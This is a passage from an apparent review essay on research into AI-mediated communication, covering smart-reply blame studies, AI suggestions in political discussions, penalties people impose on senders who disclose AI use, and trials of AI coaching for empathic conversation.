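| Agreement, WhatsApp | 51.8% | 48.2% | not offered |
| Agreement, Allo | 48.3% | 47.5% | 4.3% |
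| No agreement, WhatsApp | 16.5% | 83.5% | not offered |
| No agreement, Allo | 20.1% | 64.0% | 15.8% |

After a failure, the partner's share of the blame was almost 20 points lower on Allo, and most of the difference went to the AI. A few students blamed the AI heavily, which raised its average share; without the most extreme answers, it was 7.5%. The title borrows a phrase for people, such as pilots, who take the blame when an automated system fails, but here some of the blame shifted from a person to the AI.

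Some of this shift may come from the questionnaire. Only students on Allo had a third option, and people tend to use the options they are given. The students who reached agreement put very little there, so having the option probably doesn't fully explain the result, though these students also had fewer problems to explain. It would have been better to offer everyone a third option, such as "the app".

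For interpersonal skill, the most interesting result may be how much of the blame the students assigned to themselves. If AI gave people an excuse, we would expect them to blame themselves less after a failed conversation, and they might learn less from their mistakes. The students blamed their partner less on Allo, but blamed themselves slightly more, though the difference in self-blame could easily be due to chance. However, the partner's script had ruined the conversation, so the students had few mistakes of their own to excuse.

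Trust in the partner was also higher on Allo, whether or not the pair reached agreement. Hohenstein and Jung had expected the opposite. The partner never sent a smart reply, so the increase must have come from the student's side. The researchers suspect that the cheerful suggestions put students in a trusting frame of mind. But it is hard to rule out a difference between the apps, because the two groups used apps from different companies. In the later experiment, everyone used the same app, and having smart replies did not make people rate their partners as warmer or more cooperative.

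### Live discussions with language models

Current systems can suggest arguments as well as pleasantries. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* describes an early example by Argyle and colleagues (2023), in which a language model offered people in political discussions more polite and validating versions of their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and participants' policy views did not shift systematically.

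The paper's own experiment had 711 participants, most of whom took part in the summer of 2025. They discussed a divisive topic, such as immigration, in groups of three or four over four three-minute rounds, and could change groups between rounds. Some had no AI, while others saw a new suggestion from the language model GPT-4o whenever someone in their group posted a message. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to reinforce the user's stance, "even if it is divisive". In the other, the model also received the other group members' stances, and its instructions were to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

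Participants used AI for far more of the conversation than the smart-reply users had. The model wrote 45% of messages in the first version and 37% in the second, and participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used unedited. Use varied widely, and about a fifth of participants used no suggestions. Those who used the most also posted the most, so a minority of heavy users could shape the tone of a group's conversation.

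The effects depended on the model's instructions. When it was told to suggest common ground, messages were more positive and groups became more mixed in opinion over the rounds. When it was told to reinforce people's own views, the number of messages rose by up to 38%, but groups did not become more mixed, and the gap in opinion between groups widened faster than it did without AI. A company that measured a product's success by activity would presumably favour the second version.

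In May 2026 the researchers ran another group without AI suggestions. These participants saw a line on the screen asking them to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone. Their messages were slightly more positive than those of people with no help, by 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their groups did not become more mixed. People with the common-ground suggestions gained 0.136 across all their messages and 0.047 in the messages they wrote themselves. Their own writing therefore improved about as much as that of people who saw the single line of advice, and most of the remaining gain came from text the model wrote. The comparison is rough because the instructed group took part many months later.

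The improvement in people's own writing doesn't show that seeing suggestions is enough to change what they type. Everyone in those groups had the suggestions, so a participant might have written more warmly because they picked up the model's phrasing or because the rest of the group was being nice.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Each group had either no AI or one of four tools: a chatbot to consult, suggested replies, feedback on draft comments, or ideas for starting a conversation.

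All four tools made comments longer, with the chatbot raising the average from 19 words to 29. None of the tools improved participants' overall opinion of the discussion. Participants found comments less informative and of lower quality in the groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters, and every tool led to more "dislike" reactions. Recipients responded best to suggested replies, giving more "love" reactions and rating the replies to their own comments slightly higher than people without AI did. This may be partly because people who picked a suggested reply chose an agreeing one about half the time and a disagreeing one about a fifth of the time.

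How much of the wording people left to the AI depended on the tool. Only 13% to 16% of chatbot users' comments overlapped directly with the chatbot's text, and a quarter of their requests were for fact-checking, so this use was closer to AI-guided communication than to drafting. The feedback tool left the writing to users, who could ignore the feedback, and they posted 42% of their comments about cats unchanged. They revised more when the subject was oats or politics. Such feedback could in principle teach people something, as it is meant to in rehearsal, but the experiment did not test whether people who had used the tool then wrote better comments without it.

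Participants also often suspected each other of using AI. On average, they thought that 38% to 44% of the others in their group were using it when a tool was available, compared with 14% when there was none. The 14% figure reflects false alarms, since nobody in those groups had a tool. Suspicion may have been higher in the other groups more because people who had a tool could guess that others did than because they were good at spotting AI text. Even so, many described other people's comments as robotic or generic. A 29-word paragraph gives readers more to be suspicious of than a short suggested reply such as "Sounds good!"

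The smart-reply and language-model results conflict less than they seem to. Hohenstein and colleagues asked whether a partner was warm and cooperative, while Møller and colleagues asked whether comments were informative and well written. A short, cheerful reply can make someone seem warmer without making their comments more informative or better written. All these experiments also involved strangers. A friend who has read someone's messages for ten years would be much more likely to notice a change in style, and would have more reason to mind.

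### What happens when the suggestions stop

These experiments use random assignment, one of the requirements of a direct test, and mostly involve real people on both sides. But the AI stays on until the conversation ends, so when a partner rates someone as warmer, the rating reflects both the person and the suggestions.

Looking only at the messages people typed themselves does not solve the problem, because people chose which messages to type. A person might tap a suggestion whenever the discussion became tense and type only when it was easy. Their typed messages would then look pleasant even if they had never dealt with a disagreement unaided.

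Participants in the political discussions practised less when they had AI suggestions. The reported estimates imply that they wrote about 14 messages each themselves, compared with about 19 for participants without AI. If that difference lasted for years, it would be the loss of practice that critics fear, but twelve minutes of chat is far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

The researchers could have learned more by adding a fifth round with the suggestions switched off for everyone. If people who had used the common-ground suggestions then wrote more constructively than people who had never had AI, they would have learned something from the examples. If they wrote less constructively, they might have come to rely on the help. Testing whether an improvement lasted would require bringing the same people back weeks later to disagree with someone new.

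## Experiments on how people judge senders who use AI

Researchers usually study the disclosure penalty with vignette experiments, in which participants read about a case, usually fictional, and judge it. The researchers vary the details of the case at random. For example, two groups might read the same apology from a friend, Alex, but one group is told that Alex wrote it and the other that a chatbot did. The penalty is how much lower the second group rates Alex.

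Showing everyone the same text isolates the effect of knowing that the sender used AI, but in real life AI also changes the text. A person who struggles to write might make a better impression with an openly AI-drafted apology than with a clumsy one of their own, and these experiments cannot detect that.

### Personal and practical tasks

*Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, covers the widest range of tasks, with six preregistered studies of 3,935 British participants. Participants judged people who had used AI for practical tasks, such as writing computer code or planning a day's schedule, or for personal messages, such as love letters, apology notes or wedding vows. AI users often made a worse impression than people who did the work themselves. The criticism was mild for practical tasks. For personal messages, participants saw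 the AI user as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, and thought less of the message itself.

Having a chatbot write a recipe harms a person's reputation much less than having it write vows, even though both save effort. This pattern counts against the idea that people simply dislike laziness.

The researchers also looked for circumstances that might excuse the AI user. Participants still thought worse of people who finished the task themselves after getting help from AI, gave good reasons for using it, or were honest about it. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that good writing did not remove this negative judgment either.

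Disclosing AI use in practical work can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants had consistently less trust in people and companies that disclosed their AI use than in those that did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives figures for some of these effects. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

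One possible reason these results differ from the mild criticism of AI-written code and schedules is that the students and clients expected a particular person's judgement, which people don't expect in a schedule. The studies also measured different judgements. Someone can stop trusting a designer to deliver good work without thinking the designer is cold or selfish.

### The AI's share of the writing

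In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) tested how readers' opinions of an author depend on the share of a text attributed to AI. Each of the 261 Japanese participants read four texts from a set of 18, which included a gratitude letter, a diary entry and an encyclopaedia article. Participants rated the author, were told that AI had written or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written every text, so the quality of the writing did not depend on the stated percentage.

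The more of a text readers were told AI had contributed, the lower they rated the writer's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted further contact. Writers of personal letters lost more trust, perceived caring and likability than writers of factual texts, but this extra loss did not grow detectably with the AI's share. Some readers seem to object to any AI use in a personal message. One doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had supplied 10% of it.

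Participants also explained their ratings. The table shows the number of comments about the three personal letters (to an old friend, to someone the writer wanted to thank, and to a friend in hospital) and three factual texts.

| Reader's comment | Personal letters | Factual texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is out of place here | 29 | 4 |
| The text lost warmth or sincerity | 22 | 7 |
| The style is mechanical or unnatural | 21 | 22 |
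| The author made too little effort | 10 | 11 |
| The author seems less credible or expert | 7 | 39 |
| Approving or neutral | 66 | 72 |

Readers complained about factual texts about as often as letters, but for different reasons. They questioned whether the writer of a factual text knew the subject, and whether letter writers meant what they wrote. Complaints about effort were equally rare for both, so effort alone does not explain why AI use hurts personal messages more. Readers may have partly imagined the mechanical style they complained about, since the same model also wrote the sentences they believed a person had written.

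A weakness of the design is that participants who answer the same questions before and after a disclosure can guess that the researchers expect their answers to change. Nakano and colleagues also grouped the apology letter with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article as persuasive writing, so their averages do not show how much AI harms an apology.

According to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), participants in an experiment by Glikson and Asscher (2023) found an apology written with AI less authentic and less sincere, and were less willing to forgive the sender. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate or to correct grammar. This fits the earlier argument that a person writing in a second language has a good excuse for using AI.

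Light use of AI also did little harm at work. Cardon and Coman showed 1,100 people emails from managers and highlighted the parts that AI had written or edited. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon says that a little editing brought almost no penalty. When AI had written most of the email, participants saw the manager as uncaring and less competent, and some questioned whether the manager deserved the job. People judged their own use of AI more leniently. Cardon thinks this is because they assume that they check their own AI drafts carefully and that managers don't.

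Other researchers have found that even limited AI help makes people judge the sender more harshly. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report an "AI penalty" for messages written with AI assistance as well as for messages written entirely by AI. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. The studies may disagree partly because participants learned about the AI in different ways. Cardon and Coman's participants could see exactly which words came from AI, whereas people who are told that AI was used "only for proofreading" have to take the sender's word for it.

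### Thanks, apologies, boasts and blame

Most of these studies use messages that would normally make a sender look good. If people simply dislike AI users, an AI label should also hurt the sender of an unpleasant message. If the label instead makes any message weaker evidence about the sender, a kind message should help the sender less, and a cold message should hurt them less.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested these predictions with a fictional friend, John, who helps organise neighbourhood events. John thanked the participant, blamed them, apologised or boasted, depending on how an event had gone and who had organised it. Half the messages carried a note that AI had helped write parts of them.

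In the first of two studies, 119 participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and did the same for a cold person. The researchers divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of both ratings. Ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give a score of 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message does not help tell warm people from cold ones.

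Without a label, apologies averaged 0.75 and blaming messages averaged 0.39. With an AI label, both averaged 0.50, so participants learned nothing about John's warmth from either. The recipient in the signalling example also learned nothing about the sender from a message when every indifferent sender used AI. The drop for apologies was clear, but the rise for blaming messages was small enough to be due to chance.

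The second study asked 280 people to rate John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth, no label | Warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label lowered John's warmth rating by about one point when he apologised and slightly less when he gave thanks. His rating rose slightly when he boasted or blamed, but those rises could easily be chance, and with about 35 people in each group the study could also have missed a small drop. The results still make it unlikely that an AI label is equally damaging whatever the message. John also seemed warmer when he apologised with AI help than when he wrote a boast himself.

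These findings help explain why students blamed an unhelpful chat partner less when the app offered smart replies. Harsh words are weaker evidence about a partner when nobody can be sure the partner wrote them without help.

Khadpe and colleagues also asked participants who saw the label why they thought John had used AI. Participants gave 145 reasons in total. The most common, given 73 times, was that John needed help finding the right words. Another 30 were that the subject was sensitive and AI helped to manage his feelings or the reader's. Participants mentioned lack of time 22 times, laziness 11 times and disregard for the other person 9 times.

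Some recipients may therefore read AI use as a sign of care, since a person who gets help to avoid hurting a friend is making an effort for that friend. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers asked why John had used AI, not whether using it was considerate. A participant could think he meant well but still rate him less warm than if he had written the message himself. This may have happened with the apologies, where the average rating fell even though few people said anything harsh about his motives.

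### Messages without a label

Everyday messages rarely come with a label identifying who wrote them, so Zhu and Molnar compared labelled messages with unlabelled ones. In November 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, with minimal editing.

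After participants read the email, the researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had generated the whole text, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group neither where the text came from nor that the study concerned AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. The researchers combined the ratings into a score, with 0 as the average across all participants.

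| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use was 1.69 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large. But people who knew nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as favourably as people who believed Alex had written it.

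The third group's ratings allow a rough estimate of suspicion. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader averages two impressions, weighting each by its probability:

impression = (chance Alex wrote it × 0.39) + (chance a chatbot wrote it × −0.94)

The score was 1.33 lower when people were certain that a chatbot wrote the email than when they were certain that Alex did. The uncertain group's score was 0.26 lower than the score for an email by Alex, or about a fifth of that difference. From this, Zhu and Molnar put the implied chance that a chatbot wrote the email at 19.4%. The same calculation gives a figure close to zero for people who had no information, though the margin of error allows for an average suspicion of up to about 6%.

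Zhu and Molnar call these impressions "overly positive", partly because 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. That comparison confuses the share of people who use AI with the share of messages it writes. Someone who had AI polish one message out of a hundred would count toward the 46%. The share of messages that a chatbot writes in full could be well below 19%, in which case participants reminded about AI were too suspicious. The experiment does show that participants hardly considered AI unless something prompted them to.

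*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports a second experiment, seven months later, with much the same result. The 654 American participants read a social media post about an internship, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, or a dating profile, and again treated unlabelled messages as a person's own work.

People who often sent AI-written or AI-edited messages were no more likely to suspect that others did, and were only slightly more lenient when they knew a sender had used AI. People may think of AI writing as more common among strangers than among people they know. In the first experiment, participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and other close contacts had.

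In 2019 experiments, Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Some participants believed that the hosts had written every profile, and others believed that an AI system had written every one. Both groups rated the hosts' trustworthiness at an average of 66.64 out of 100.

In two further experiments, participants distrusted hosts when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. For one experiment, the researchers had selected some profiles that other people thought sounded like AI. Labelling these profiles as AI-generated lowered their hosts' ratings by about four points compared with the other hosts. Jakesch and colleagues named this distrust the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade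 Runner*.

The unlabelled mixture in 2019 resembles Zhu and Molnar's uncertain condition more than ordinary life, because the researchers had told participants to expect some AI. The same may apply to the live group discussions, in which people estimated how many of the others were using AI, since a direct question about AI can make people suspicious even when the conversation did not. Molnar suspects that teachers have become vigilant because AI comes up so often at work, and plans to test what makes people suspicious elsewhere.

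### The incentive to conceal

Senders have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, because readers penalize them when they do and generally don't suspect it when they don't. On Zhu and Molnar's scale, Alex scored 0.43 for an AI-written email when nobody mentioned its origin and −0.94 when the reader knew. In Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar points out that people who use AI secretly get the benefits at almost no risk, while those who admit it damage their reputations. People who write their own messages may also be at a disadvantage if others' AI drafts are more polished.

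Recipients who don't suspect AI use give senders credit for an AI-drafted apology as if they had written it themselves. If recipients noticed and minded, the risk to their reputation might discourage people from using AI to write apologies, and they would have a reason to keep practising the skill.

The main risk of hiding AI use is being found out. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Hiding it can still work out better if exposure is unlikely. Suppose, as an invented figure, that being caught would lower the impression of Alex to −2. Hiding the AI's role would then give a better average score than admitting it as long as the chance of being caught is below about 56%. At 56%, the average score for hiding it is (0.44 × 0.43) + (0.56 × −2), or about −0.93, which is nearly equal to the −0.94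 for admitting it.

That calculation covers one message, but friends exchange hundreds. If each AI-drafted message had a 2% chance of being detected, someone who sent 50 would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once. Discovery might also make the friend doubt earlier messages. The risk is probably greater between friends than in an experiment with a single email, although it depends on whether friends can spot AI text.

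*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) compared early and late disclosure of AI use directly, but for public health messages. It reports that the 1,500 participants did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages unless told. Disclosure at the start made the message less credible and reduced what people learned from it by 17%, but preserved the institution's credibility. Finding out afterwards substantially damaged people's trust in the source. An institution that expects to be found out eventually should therefore disclose early, even though this weakens the message.

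A friend's apology could follow the same pattern, though discovering the AI use would hurt more. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she felt deeply hurt when she learned that her partner's wedding vows came from ChatGPT. One post cannot show how common this reaction is, but it does show that years of other evidence about a partner do not always lessen the hurt.

### Guilt among senders

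*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of participants imagined sending heartfelt messages to people they loved. Those who imagined using AI for an appreciation email, a birthday card or a love letter expected to feel guiltier than those who imagined writing it themselves.

The sender's guilt seems to come from taking credit for someone else's words, whether a person or a machine supplied them. People felt as guilty about having a friend secretly write the message as about using AI, but they felt no guilt about sending a greeting card with a printed verse, which also saves the effort of writing. The guilt was weaker when the message never reached the recipient, and when the recipient was an acquaintance rather than someone close to the sender.

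Guilt could discourage people, especially in close relationships, from hiding AI use that recipients fail to detect. But these participants only imagined the situation, and people may feel less guilty when they are tired and a good draft is already on the screen. Almost half of Zhu and Molnar's participants had recently used AI for messages. Cardon's finding that people excuse their own AI use suggests how they might cope with any guilt. Someone who changes a few words in a draft may come to think of it as their own.

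In the British studies, senders who were honest about using AI still made a poor impression, so recipients were not objecting only to deception. Confessing would presumably ease a sender's guilt about deceiving someone, but it may not repair the impression as the sender might expect.

### Effort, honesty, authenticity and competence

A recipient might think less of an AI user because the message took little effort, because the sender passed off a machine's words as their own, or because the sender seems unable to write. The recipient may also doubt that the message expresses the sender's own thoughts and feelings, which researchers call low perceived authenticity. These judgements are hard to separate because they tend to worsen together. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, the ratings of Alex's ten traits were so closely related that they almost amounted to a single opinion of Alex.

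Deception cannot be the main cause of the disclosure penalty, because a sender who discloses AI use is being honest about it. Deception may explain why the penalty is larger when someone else exposes the AI use.

Effort is a better-supported explanation. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* concludes that reduced effort matters because people infer from it that the work is less authentically the sender's own and that the sender cares less. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, participants rated how much time and mental effort Alex had put into the message and how accurately it reflected Alex's feelings. Those who knew that a chatbot had written it gave lower ratings for all three. According to Dolan, differences in perceived mental effort and accuracy completely accounted for the penalty.

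"Completely" describes a statistical result and is weaker than it sounds. The researchers randomly assigned the label but not the beliefs about effort and accuracy. A participant who disliked Alex for using AI might have rated Alex's effort lower as a result, and the analysis would wrongly show low effort as the cause of the dislike. To separate the effect of effort from that of AI use, an experiment would have to vary the two independently. For example, one Alex might spend an hour correcting a chatbot's draft until it said exactly what Alex meant, while another might write an apology unaided in a minute. If participants judged the first Alex more favorably, effort would matter more than AI use.

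Schilke and Reimann offer a different account in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They propose that people first see AI use as unusual, which leads them to question whether the person is committed to the work and whether the result is authentic, and so to trust the person less. They asked 130 Americans about an acquaintance in human resources who shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and the researchers analysed their explanations. The other 54 had no such concerns.

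People's explanations fitted the theory, but the questions had guided them towards it. For instance, the researchers defined one kind of appropriateness as doing what is right and sincere, then found that people's answers about it often concerned authenticity. A later vignette experiment was also consistent with the proposed sequence. But as in Zhu and Molnar's study, the researchers measured the intermediate beliefs instead of assigning them, so the results do not show which belief came first.

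In the experiments about John, the AI label lowered his perceived competence from 4.70 to 4.09 out of 7 across all four kinds of message, including the boasts and blame, where it did not lower his perceived warmth. People seem to take AI use as a sign of limited ability whatever the message. In the Japanese study, AI use lowered a writer's perceived competence less for personal letters than for factual texts, but it lowered trust more. Someone who gets an AI-drafted apology from a friend probably worries more about whether it is sincere than about how well the friend writes.

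Doubts about competence may therefore be one reason people judge senders who use AI more harshly in general, while doubts about care and authenticity may make those judgments harsher still for personal messages. None of these experiments varied all of these beliefs independently, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

### Friends, conversations and changing norms

Participants in most of these studies judged a fictional stranger, or a "friend" they had just read about. They had no shared history with the sender and nothing at stake, and they based their ratings on a single reading of one message. A real friend who doubts an apology can ask about it and see whether the sender turns up on time for the next dinner. The friendship could recover from a disappointing message, or the message could confirm a suspicion that had been growing for months. The experiments also didn't measure whether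 people acted on their judgements.

The penalty may shrink as AI becomes an ordinary way to write. The Airbnb experiments give some reason to expect this, because participants trusted hosts no less when they believed AI had written every profile. Schilke and Reimann's theory does too, because it holds that the loss of trust begins with AI use seeming unusual. If that is right, the penalty should be smaller in workplaces where everyone drafts with AI. Researchers could test this now by showing the same email to people from workplaces with different levels of AI use.

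There are also reasons to expect the penalty to last. Familiarity with AI reduced it only a little in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, and Schilke and Reimann found a smaller but persistent loss of trust among people with favourable attitudes to technology. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

AI use may also be more of a problem in an apology than in an Airbnb profile. A guest mainly wants a clean room and an honest host, and a profile can promise both whether a person or AI writes it. Someone who has waited an hour in a restaurant wants to know that their friend is sorry. If everyone used AI for apologies, the recipient might not resent any particular sender for it, but would still need another way to find out whether the sender was sorry.

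## Trials of practice with a simulated partner

When people rehearse with an AI, their friend receives no AI-written text to judge, so the main question is whether rehearsal makes them better at the real conversation. The main trials so far mostly concern comforting or counselling someone, which overlaps with apologising but isn't the same skill. A consistent finding is that people who practised without feedback improved little or not at all.

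### One training session

A typical session consists of a scenario, a conversation, feedback and another attempt. Kumar and colleagues published two conversations from their experiment, Lend an Ear, both by a participant who improved more than most. In the first, GPT-4o played Rachel, a 28-year-old designer in New York whose mother had just been diagnosed with cancer. In the model's background story, Rachel's friends kept telling her everything would be okay, when she needed someone to acknowledge how overwhelmed she felt.

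The participant's mother had had cancer the year before. They told Rachel to take things "one day at a time" and to take a leave of absence, and mentioned that they had gone home for a month themselves. The advice was well meant, but Rachel hadn't asked for it, and the participant said little about how Rachel felt.

After four minutes the conversation ended, and GPT-4o, now acting as a coach, gave about 120 words of feedback. Its instructions were to be encouraging, suggest better wording and explain why that wording would help. One example in the instructions replaces "Were you happy with that job?" with "How did you feel about that job?", because the second question allows a fuller answer. Participants could also ask the coach questions, and many asked things like "How do I validate emotions?"

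They then talked to a new partner with a different problem. In the third conversation, the same participant talked to Dan, whose father had died the week before. They asked Dan what he most wished he had told his father and what his fondest memory of him was. They also wrote that Dan's father "wouldnt want you to feel sad", which plays down Dan's grief a little, but they gave no advice and didn't talk about themselves.

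### Gains after coaching

All 968 participants in Lend an Ear had three conversations, the first before any training. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no training, two videos by a communication expert (92 seconds in all), the AI coach, or both. GPT-4o then scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on each of the three helpful and three unhelpful behaviours described earlier. The overall score is the sum of the helpful scores minus the sum of the unhelpful ones, and ranges from −12 to 12.

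The videos raised the overall score by about 1.6 points, the coach by 2.8, and the two together by 3.7. Averages like these could come from a small gain for everyone or a large gain for a few, so Kumar and colleagues also calculated a reliable change index for each person. It compares the person's change with the amount by which scores vary by chance:

index = (average of conversations 2 and 3 − score in conversation 1) ÷ standard error of the change

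Some variation is inevitable because a person may find it easier to comfort someone about a lost job than about a dying parent. The researchers estimated this variation from the control group. They called a change reliable if the index was 1.96 or higher, or -1.96 or lower, which would happen by chance alone about 5% of the time.

Suppose a person's scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance is then 9 for the first conversation and 4.5 for the average of the other two. The standard error of the difference is √(9 + 4.5), or about 3.7, so the person's score has to rise by 1.96 × 3.7, or about 7.2 points, to count as a reliable improvement. Someone who gained 5 points may have improved, but the index can't distinguish that from chance.

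| Training | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% |

Coaching clearly helped some people a great deal. Most coached participants didn't pass the threshold for a "reliable" gain, though many of them probably made smaller gains. The whole experiment took about 20 minutes, so it couldn't show whether any gains lasted.

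The coach raised people's scores for inviting their partner to say more by 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for the videos, but the two reduced unsolicited advice by almost the same amount. People can probably learn from a video not to try to fix a friend's problem. But asking a good question depends on what the friend has just said, so comments on one's own messages may be more useful for learning that skill.

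Coached participants wrote about as many messages and words as before, but they used the words differently.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Participants' self-reported empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. They were hardly better at judging what they had just done. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", and 74% said the same about encouraging their partner to say more. The AI judge rated only 9% and 18%, respectively, as having done so effectively.

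People can feel for someone but not know how to express it, which Kumar and colleagues call the "silent empathy effect." The speed of the improvement fits this explanation, since twenty minutes is unlikely to make anyone more caring but is long enough to learn to ask someone what the hardest part has been.

The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. The main questionnaire measures how easily people catch other people's emotions, for example whether their own leg hurts when a film character injures a leg. Wanting to comfort a friend is different, so a weak relationship with comforting is not very surprising. The judge also looked for paraphrasing as a sign of understanding. The participant whose own mother had been ill may have understood Rachel better than most people could, and a real friend who knew about the illness might have sensed that understanding without any paraphrasing.

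### What human readers preferred

GPT-4o both coached participants and scored their conversations, so they could have learned to raise their scores without getting better at comforting people. To check this, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to read pairs of conversations about the same problem and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the AI scores differed by one point, readers chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is about chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten. The scores therefore usually match ordinary readers' judgments, at least when the difference is large.

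The coach's average effect was only about three points. Kumar and colleagues say an observer would prefer the conversation after training about two thirds of the time. For a gain of that size, their fitted statistical model gives a range of 56% to 68%, depending on the scenario, so two thirds is near the top.

The readers' judgments also didn't directly test the coaching, because the researchers chose conversations to cover the full range of AI scores, regardless of who had received training. It would have been more convincing to show readers each person's first and third conversations, for both coached and uncoached people, and ask which was better. Even then, a grieving person may value different things than an onlooker does.

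### Whether coached people sound alike

A coach that gives everyone the same advice could make them all sound the same, and a friend might then find a message formulaic or suspect that AI wrote it. To test for this, Kumar and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the most similar message that another person had written in the same condition, scenario and round. The novelty score measures how far apart the two messages are in meaning, with 0 indicating the same meaning and higher scores indicating a greater difference.

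Messages from people who had only the AI coach were not significantly less novel than those of the control group. In the group that had both forms of training, novelty was lower by a small but statistically significant 0.024 in the third conversation. The researchers also had four language models play the supporter. The models' average novelty was between 0.18 and 0.20, whereas a random sample of people averaged 0.44. The tenth of human conversations that scored highest on the test had a novelty of 0.35 to 0.38, so doing well on it does seem to go with sounding somewhat more like everyone else.

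Participants rarely copied whole sentences from the coach, but in about a quarter of coached conversations they reused a short phrase from its examples, such as "it sounds like" or "tell me more". An AI detector flagged the writing of 3 of 50 participants from the coached group and 7 of 50 from the control group, so there was no sign that coaching made people's writing more like AI text. But these participants had received feedback only twice, and someone who consulted the same coach every week for a year might pick up much more of its phrasing.

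### Practice with and without feedback

People in the Lend an Ear control group practised three times and got no better. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined the role of feedback more closely. The trial recruited 94 novice counsellors, most with some education in psychology, social work or nursing, to use a system called CARE.

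Each counsellor held text conversations with three simulated patients. The first was a man lonely over the holidays, the second a veteran trying to reconnect with his children, and the third a young adult with low mood. In the second conversation, which lasted 20 minutes, half of the counsellors, chosen at random, could see feedback on the messages they had sent. The feedback came from a model the researchers had trained on experts' comments, and included praise, criticism and alternative wording.

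The researchers compared the first and third conversations, in which nobody had feedback. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each kind of message. A reflection repeats back to the patient something they have said or implied.

| Kind of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
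| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

The clearest evidence that feedback mattered is the 15-point difference in empathy, the only statistically significant difference between the groups. The feedback group also asked better questions and reflected more than before, but the other group changed in the same direction, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), an account from the researchers' own university, says that the feedback group showed increased empathy. This slightly overstates the result, because the group's 5.4-point rise could have been due to chance. Most of the difference between the groups came from the fall in the group without feedback.

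Louie and colleagues give two reasons for the fall in empathy. First, the simulated patients didn't react differently to empathic messages, so nothing in the conversation encouraged counsellors to keep writing them. By contrast, the patients had been instructed to resist suggestions, so counsellors learned to make fewer bad ones, with or without feedback. Second, the third patient was less forthcoming than the first, which led counsellors to ask for information rather than express empathy. Since everyone met the patients in the same order, the fall may reflect the last patient's behaviour more than any harm from practice. The comparison between the groups avoids this problem because both faced the same patient.

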